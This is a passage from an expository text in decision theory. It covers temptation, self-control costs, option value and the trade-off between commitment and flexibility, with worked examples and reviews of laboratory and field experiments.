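Half the time nothing tempts her and she eats whatever has the highest u. Otherwise she follows Gul and Pesendorfer's formula. If the menu is broccoli and ice cream, she eats broccoli half the time and ice cream the other half, so the menu is worth 3. If the menu also has frozen yogurt, she eats that when tempted. Yogurt gives her 4, minus a self-control cost of 2 for passing up the ice cream, so the menu is worth (6 + 2) / 2 = 4. She also values {broccoli, yogurt} at 5 and {yogurt} at 4.

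Gul and Pesendorfer's theory rules out these preferences. If adding broccoli to {yogurt} makes their dieter better off, she must be certain to choose broccoli over yogurt. She would then never eat yogurt when broccoli was available, so adding yogurt to {broccoli, ice cream} could not help her. Ruling out these preferences requires independence as well as set betweenness.

A small change to the numbers creates a bigger problem for inferring uncertain tastes from menus. If u for yogurt is 3 instead of 4, {yogurt} and {broccoli, ice cream} are both worth 3, while the menu with all three is worth 3.5. The dieter then has a strict preference for flexibility, although she has no doubt that broccoli is best for her. She wants yogurt on the menu as protection against the ice cream.

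Dekel and colleagues replace set betweenness with two weaker axioms. The first, desire for commitment, requires every menu to contain an option such that the agent would be at least as happy committed to it as facing the whole menu. The second concerns options that improve a menu. If adding yogurt improves some menu, they infer that she would sometimes choose it from that menu, and also from any smaller menu to which it was added. If such a menu contains something she would rather be committed to than to yogurt, such as broccoli, she must strictly prefer being committed to broccoli to facing the menu. The formal axiom also covers options that are only borderline improvements.

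Given the general formula with finitely many states, these axioms hold exactly when she values a menu as an average over possible temptations. In each case she gets u of what she chooses, with the same u throughout, minus a self-control cost that may come from several temptations at once. This representation allows the snack and yogurt examples but still excludes Kreps's diner, who prefers {steak, chicken} to being committed to either meal.

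Desire for commitment requires some option in the menu to be at least as good alone as the whole menu, and monotonicity requires the menu to be at least as good as any option in it. Together they make every menu exactly as good as its best option, which is the standard rule, so the new axioms do not bring the theory any closer to Kreps's.

### Looking for people who resist

A researcher can identify people with self-control costs only by seeing them ask for a smaller menu, then giving them the larger one anyway and watching what they do. Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, did this with 120 subjects in a laboratory at New York University. The subjects had to watch a four-digit number that changed every second and type in the latest number when prompted. The five prompts came at unpredictable times over 45 minutes, and each correct answer earned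 $2.

The temptation was gossip: every subject had written down an incredible or strange event from their own life, and an assistant had picked the most entertaining story. Subjects could read it during the task, but would then be paid for only four of the prompts. They ranked three menus: no story, the story for certain, and a choice to make during the task. Half the time, subjects got the choice regardless of their ranking. Otherwise, the higher they ranked a menu, the more likely they were to get it. Subjects also said how much money or extra time they would give up to get a menu they ranked higher.

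The most common ranking put no story first, the choice second and the certain story last, which indicates self-control costs. It came from 35.8% of subjects, or 23.3% if we count a preference as strict only when the subject would pay for it. Random ranking would have produced it in 7.7% of subjects. Only 2.5% put no story first and tied the other two menus, as Strotz's diner would.

The experiment gives less support to set betweenness. In the original rankings, 34% of subjects ranked the choice strictly above both other menus, and another 7% ranked it strictly below both, perhaps because they expected to feel guilty if they read the story when they could have refused. At least two subjects in five therefore violated the axiom. The proportion falls to about a quarter if we count only preferences that subjects would pay for.

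The self-control ranking has a rival explanation. The diner values the vegetarian meal at 10, the burger at 4 and the joint menu at 7. She might resist the burger every time, with the effort reducing the value of her meal by 3. Or she might expect to give in half the time and resist without effort the other half, since the average of 10 and 4 is also 7. Toussaert calls this second possibility random indulgence. Dekel and Lipman proved in 2012 that every ranking that fits Gul and Pesendorfer's formula also fits someone who indulges at random, so we cannot tell from a ranking of menus alone which explanation is right.

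Toussaert therefore measured subjects' expectations by asking each to guess whether another person with the same ranking would read the story, offering $2 for a correct guess. Of the 43 subjects with the self-control ranking, one guessed that the other person would read it. Of the 27 in this group who were given the choice, one read the story, compared with a quarter of the other subjects given the choice.

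A yes-or-no guess cannot detect a small chance of giving in. These subjects would pay 14 cents on average to avoid having the choice, and reading the story could cost them up to $2, so even a 7% chance of reading it could explain the payment. When Toussaert asked them to rate their chances of reading it on a five-point scale, about a third chose something other than "very unlikely". But those subjects would pay no more to avoid the choice (13 cents) than subjects who chose "very unlikely" (15 cents). The amount did vary with curiosity, since subjects interested in the story would pay 20 cents and the others 7. We would expect this if they were paying to avoid the effort of resisting, although the sample is small.

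Their work also showed some sign of that effort. Among all subjects, 52% of those without access to the story answered every prompt correctly, compared with 32% of those who had the choice. Adjusting for their rankings leaves a gap of about 19 percentage points, which is only marginally significant. The low figure for Strotz's ranking may not carry over to other settings, because everything happened within two hours, which left little time for tastes to change.

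### Options that invite criticism

A larger menu can do harm without tempting anyone. Cheung and Wang's physician will see a diagnostic report before treating a patient who is equally likely to be either of two types. She values having the established and standard treatments available at 6. Suppose she can also offer an experimental treatment worth 14 for the first type and −2.5 for the second. After a report that makes the first type more likely, the experimental treatment is worth 7.4 on average and the established one only 6.4, so she would be right to use the experimental one. Having it available raises the average benefit of treatment to 6.5.

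Once everyone knows which type the patient was, a critic may compare her result with the best that any available treatment would have achieved. Cheung and Wang assume that her payoff falls by this shortfall multiplied by a number K, which measures how severe the scrutiny is. With the two original treatments, choosing the best one for each type would have achieved 8 on average, so the average shortfall is 2. With the experimental treatment also available, it would have achieved 10, so the average shortfall is 3.5. The smaller menu is therefore worth 6 − 2K and the larger one 6.5 − 3.5K, so she prefers to leave out the experimental treatment if K is greater than 1/3.

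Unlike temptation, scrutiny does not affect what she chooses from a given menu. The hindsight standard is the same whichever treatment she picks, so she always picks the best one for the patient given the report. An observer therefore cannot tell from her prescriptions alone how much she fears criticism.

Scrutiny and temptation also make different additions to a menu unwelcome. Under Cheung and Wang's main axiom, conservatism, adding an option never makes a menu worse if, for each type of patient, something already on the menu is at least as good. A treatment worth 8 for the first type and 5 for the second would meet this condition. It would raise the average benefit to 6.5 without raising the hindsight standard of 8, so the physician would welcome it however severe the scrutiny.

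Her preferences fit the general formula with positive and negative states. The positive states are the two possible reports, and the negative states are the two types of patient, because a treatment that is excellent for one type raises the standard critics will judge her by. So a negative state need not be a temptation. Someone who saw only that she had left the experimental treatment off her list might conclude that she did not trust herself with it, although she would have used it correctly.

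## What it is worth to keep options open or to close them

A person can have reasons to want a longer menu and, at the same time, reasons to want a shorter one. To weigh these reasons, we need to know how much she gains or loses from each option, and we can't learn that from a ranking of menus.

Option value is the gain from choosing after one learns one's tastes or circumstances, compared with choosing now. If option x on menu A has utility u(x, s) in state s, the option value of A is

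E[ max { u(x, s) : x ∈ A } ] − max { E[ u(x, s) ] : x ∈ A },

where E is the average over states, weighted by their probabilities. The first term is what she gets if she waits and takes the best option in each state. The second is what she gets if she picks one option today. Kreps's diner, who will want steak with probability 0.9, gets 1 by ordering at the table and 0.9 by ordering steak in advance, so her option value is 0.1.

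Option value is never negative, because the diner can always order at the table what she would have ordered in advance. It is zero if one meal is best in every mood, or if she will learn nothing before she orders. Otherwise, it depends on how much she learns. Cheung and Wang's physician gains 0.5 by choosing between her two original treatments after the report, but she would gain 2.5 if the report identified the patient's type for certain.

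### Putting a number on it

Very different values fit the diner's ranking, so Kreps's theorem does not determine the 0.1. With the values −1, −2 and −3 from Kreps's proof, the chance to choose is worth as much as the difference between the steak menu and the chicken menu. In the version with probabilities, it is worth an eighth of that difference.

Lotteries can determine the ratio. Suppose she values a random draw between menus at its average value, and is indifferent between {steak} for certain and a draw that gives her {steak, chicken} with probability 8/9 and {chicken} with probability 1/9. Then adding chicken to {steak} gains her one ninth as much value as adding steak to {chicken}, which agrees with values of 0.9 for {steak}, 0.1 for {chicken} and 1 for {steak, chicken}.

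The value of keeping options open or closing them can be measured in cents, provided that a cent is worth the same to the agent in every mood. Dean and McNeill asked workers to make eleven choices between each pair of contracts, with a different bonus attached to one contract or the other each time. A worker who chose Flex over High plus one cent gave up a cent to have the low target available. On average, workers were willing to pay 3.9 cents to add a low target of 20 sums to the High contract, and 5.4 cents if the low target was only 5 sums.

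A person's option value is what she would pay to have Flex instead of whichever single contract she prefers. These averages are not option values, because someone who prefers Low to High is partly paying for a contract she likes better.

### Decisions that cannot be undone

Long before Kreps, economists had studied the value of waiting in problems where the analyst specifies the uncertainty about the world at the start. Albert Hart argued in 1940 that a firm that expects to learn more should not plan as if its best estimates were certain. In 1974, Claude Henry, and separately Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, applied the idea to irreversible decisions, such as building on wild land.

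Suppose a dam is worth 6, and the valley it would flood will turn out to be worth either 10 or 0, with equal probability. The planner will find out which in a year. The valley is worth 5 on average, so a planner who looks only at averages builds the dam now. If she waits, she keeps the valley half the time and builds the dam the other half, which gives her (10 + 6) / 2 = 8 on average. The option value is 8 − 6 = 2, and she should wait unless the delay would lose her more than that. This is true even if she doesn't mind risk, because she can still build the dam next year but can't restore the valley once it is flooded.

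The planner's option value has the same formula as the diner's, but the planner can get hers wrong because the probabilities and values come from evidence about the valley. If she builds at once, we can tell her that she has overlooked an option value of 2. If Kreps's diner is indifferent between {steak} and {steak, chicken}, then under the theorem there is no state in which she prefers chicken, and her option value is zero by construction. We therefore can't use a theory that infers uncertainty from choices to show that someone has kept too few options open.

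### Salad or burger

Precommitment gives up option value in exchange for protection from temptation. Suppose a diner can either commit to salad or keep a burger available. With probability 0.2 her tastes will change in a way she endorses today, perhaps after a long day of exercise, and the burger will be worth 5 more to her than the salad. With probability q she will give in to a craving and eat a burger that, by her present judgment, is worth 4 less to her than the salad. Otherwise she will eat the salad without any trouble.

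Compared with commitment, keeping the burger available is worth

0.2 × 5 − 4q = 1 − 4q,

so commitment is better when q is greater than 0.25. Now suppose there is also a probability of 0.1 that she will have a craving and resist it, at a self-control cost of 2. Keeping the burger is then worth 0.8 − 4q, and the threshold falls to 0.2. Cravings that she resists count in favor of commitment even though they never change what she eats.

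The calculation requires the diner to decide today which of her future wishes to respect. If she also endorsed the craving, she would have no reason to commit. She cannot rely on asking the waiter to serve a burger only when she has good reason to want one, because the waiter cannot tell a good reason from a craving.

### Committing to part of a plan

A diner choosing between two meals can only commit to one or keep both open, but someone deciding how much to save can rule out some amounts and leave the rest open. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) worked out in *Commitment vs. Flexibility* which amounts she should rule out.

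In their model, a person divides a sum between spending now, c, and saving for later, k. Just before choosing, she learns her current need, θ, which nobody else can observe. In advance, she judges her choices by θU(c) + W(k), but when she chooses, she maximizes θU(c) + βW(k). If β is less than 1, she gives the future less weight than she planned to. She can restrict her choices before she learns θ.

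The results are easy to calculate if both utilities are logarithms. Suppose she has 90 to divide, β is 0.8, and θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5. The best rule is then that she must save at least 40:

| Need (θ) | Savings she would want, judged in advance | Savings with no rule | Savings with a minimum of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 | 55.4 | 55.4 |
| 1 | 45 | 40 | 40 |
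| 1.25 | 40 | 35.1 | 40 |
| 1.5 | 36 | 31.3 | 40 |

The minimum affects her only when θ is above 1. Her need in those cases averages 1.25, and with that need she would want to save 40. The rule makes her save too much when her need is greatest and too little when it is small, but correcting either error would give her more room to overspend or less room to respond to her needs.

She needs a higher minimum when temptation is stronger. If β is 0.6, the minimum rises to about 43 and binds six times in seven. If β is 0.5, it rises to 45 and always binds, so she has no flexibility left. She can impose the rule on herself by putting the minimum into an account she can't touch until later.

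A minimum is the best possible rule only if large needs do not become rare too quickly. With F(θ) as the probability that her need is below θ, and f(θ) as its density, the condition is that

(1 − β)θf(θ) + F(θ)

never falls as θ rises, up to the need at which the minimum starts to bind. When β is 0.8, this allows the density to fall by up to about 6% for each 1% increase in need. To see why the density matters, suppose she also bans a narrow range of amounts above the minimum. Anyone who would have saved an amount in that range must now save a little more or a little less. If smaller needs are much more common than larger ones, most of the people affected will save more, and the ban helps.

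Amador and colleagues proved that a minimum-savings rule is optimal exactly when this condition holds. They also made two broader claims about plans that waste money, such as one that lets a person spend more today only if she pays a penalty that benefits nobody. They said that such waste is unnecessary when there are only two possible levels of need, and that with a continuous range it is unnecessary for people with the greatest need. *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"* (Ambrus and Egorov, 2013) showed that both claims are wrong, but it did not correct the condition for a minimum-savings rule.

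The model has the same inference problem as the restaurant example. A person who saves 40 may have a need of 1 and be giving too little weight to the future, or have a need of 1.25 and be following her plan exactly. We cannot tell from her savings alone whether a minimum would help her.

### What people will pay for

Dean and McNeill found much more demand for flexibility than for commitment. Of the 239 workers, 124 passed the screening. Among those 124, 35% wanted flexibility in the baseline version and 6% wanted commitment. If they had picked at random among all the consistent rankings, 17% would have wanted flexibility and 42% commitment.

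The workers' effort was consistent with what they would pay for. Before stating any preferences, each worker had done one session under each contract. Among those who would pay to add the low target to High, 37% had stopped at the low target under Flex, compared with 9% of the others. Among those who would pay to add the high target to Low, 77% had reached it, compared with 42% of the others. But each worker used Flex only once before the choice, so these figures compare different people and do not establish that any one person's willingness to work varied from session to session.

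Dean and McNeill found little sign that workers also wanted the low target in case they ran out of time. Among workers who had at some point been too slow to finish 50 sums, 17% wanted flexibility, compared with 39% of the rest.

In a separate treatment, Dean and McNeill made the high target uncertain. It was either 30 or 70 sums, with equal probability, and workers learned which only after choosing a contract. Of the 61 workers who passed the screening, 41% would pay for flexibility, compared with 23% when the target was certain to be 30 and 16% when it was certain to be 70. This is good evidence that uncertainty makes people pay for flexibility. But the workers were uncertain about the task, as the planner was about the valley, so the result does not establish that uncertainty about tastes caused the demand for flexibility in the baseline version.

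Someone who expects to be tempted should pay to have fewer options later, while someone who expects to learn something should pay to have more. Casari (2009), in *Pre-commitment and flexibility in a time decision experiment*, used this difference to investigate why people abandon their plans. He found widespread commitment and concluded that changing preferences explained the reversals better than uncertainty did. The strength of this evidence depends on whether free commitment counts. Most of those who reversed their choices committed when it was free, but an indifferent person may do the same. Far fewer would pay $2 to commit, and Casari defined a preference for commitment as willingness to pay for it.

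In a later experiment, by contrast, Casari and Dragone (2015), in *Choice reversal without temptation*, recorded people's plans and followed them over several dates. They found widespread choice reversals along with demand for flexibility, and concluded that impatience and present bias did not fully explain people's behavior.

Cofone (2026), in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, applied Casari's approach to personal data. People often say they value privacy and then give it up for very little, and Cofone wanted to know whether they were giving in to temptation or responding to risks they could not assess. The 357 participants could choose a $5 Starbucks voucher, or a $7 voucher if they let a promotional website publish their name and favorite drink. They could decide at once or wait a week for an email with more information about the website. The vouchers arrived on the same date either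 way.

In one group waiting was free. In a second group it reduced the value of either voucher by $1, and in a third group choosing at once did so:

| | Chose privacy at once | Chose disclosure at once | Waited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting free | 25.2% | 52.9% | 21.8% |
| Waiting cost $1 | 20.3% | 65.3% | 14.4% |
| Choosing at once cost $1 | 10.0% | 29.2% | 60.8% |

Cofone compares the 14.4% who paid to wait with the 10% who paid to lock in privacy and concludes that people value flexibility more than precommitment. These figures represent 17 and 12 people, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance. Cofone gives more weight to the rise in the share who waited, from 21.8% to 60.8%, when choosing at once became costly. But someone who did not care when she chose would also wait if it earned her an extra dollar, so the rise is weak evidence that people wanted to keep their options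 open.

The last row of the table is also hard to reconcile with a general taste for flexibility. Of the 120 participants in that group, 47 gave up a dollar to choose at once, although waiting would have let them choose between better versions of both vouchers. Most of them chose disclosure, so they were not protecting themselves from a temptation to disclose. They may just have wanted to be finished, which Cofone suggests as a reason so few people waited even when waiting was free. Some of the 12 who chose privacy may have had the same motive.

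The experiment also gave people little reason to commit. Someone who answered the email immediately still had to wait a week for the voucher, so even the later choice offered no immediate reward. The experiment does show that about one person in seven would give up a dollar and put up with another email to decide with more information.

### Why few people pay to commit themselves

Dean and McNeill suggest that people may buy so few commitment devices, such as savings accounts that block withdrawals, because they are uncertain about their preferences. Another explanation is that people do not foresee their temptations. Suppose the diner in the restaurant will give in to a craving with probability 0.3. Keeping the burger on the menu is then worth 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, so she should commit to salad. If she keeps the burger anyway, she may be making a mistake because she believes the probability is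 only 0.1. Or she may be right to keep it, because she knows the probability is 0.3 but values the burger at 7 more than the salad when she has a good reason to eat it, which makes keeping it worth 1.4 − 1.2 = 0.2.

Evidence from borrowers counts against flexibility as a general explanation for turning down commitment. In *Implicit and Explicit Commitment in Credit and Saving Contracts*, Afzal, Dadda and colleagues offered clients of a microfinance institution loans and savings plans, some with reminders, a penalty for missing an installment or an option to postpone one. The clients showed no demand for the commitment features, even though these improved repayment. If they had turned down the penalty because they wanted flexibility, they should have welcomed the option to postpone. But they disliked that option too, unless it came with reminders.

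People who buy commitment may still misjudge how they will behave, with the commitment as well as without it. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues offered contracts for going to the gym in an experiment with 1,248 people. Many accepted and exercised more as a result, but mistaken beliefs and erratic judgments of the contracts' value influenced who accepted. In *When Commitment Fails*, John (2015) let people with low incomes in the Philippines choose their own penalty for missing payments into a savings plan. The offer increased savings considerably on average, but a majority of those who took a contract appear to have chosen one that harmed them.

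Researchers usually look for such mistakes by asking people what they will do and comparing the answers with what they do. Coutts and Toussaert (2025), in *Beliefs about Choice Reversals*, point out that this method can make an uncertain person look naive. She may name the amount of work she thinks most likely, but give it only a 40% chance and expect a 60% chance of doing less. If she then does less, she won't be surprised. Predictions of a single amount also do not seem to predict who will want commitment.

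A planned experiment asks participants how likely they are to choose each possible amount of work in a week's time, from 10 to 100 screens of a simple computer task. They can then pay a penny for each amount they want to add to one menu or remove from another. A participant who pays to remove an amount she thinks she might choose is trying to restrain herself, while one who pays to keep several amounts available wants flexibility.

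Comparing the participants' stated probabilities with their later choices would show whether, as a group, they underestimate how often they will fall short of their plans. Such an underestimate would be a mistake about q, the probability of giving in to a craving in the restaurant example. The value of commitment also depends on which departures from the plan they regret and which they would have endorsed in advance, and the comparison alone would not show this.

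The evidence so far supports a demand for flexibility, but it does not show that this demand keeps people from committing themselves. The borrowers disliked having an option to postpone, and the savers chose penalties that harmed them, which suggests that misjudgment and a dislike of complicated contracts also matter. Low demand for commitment is therefore a poor guide to how much people would gain from it.
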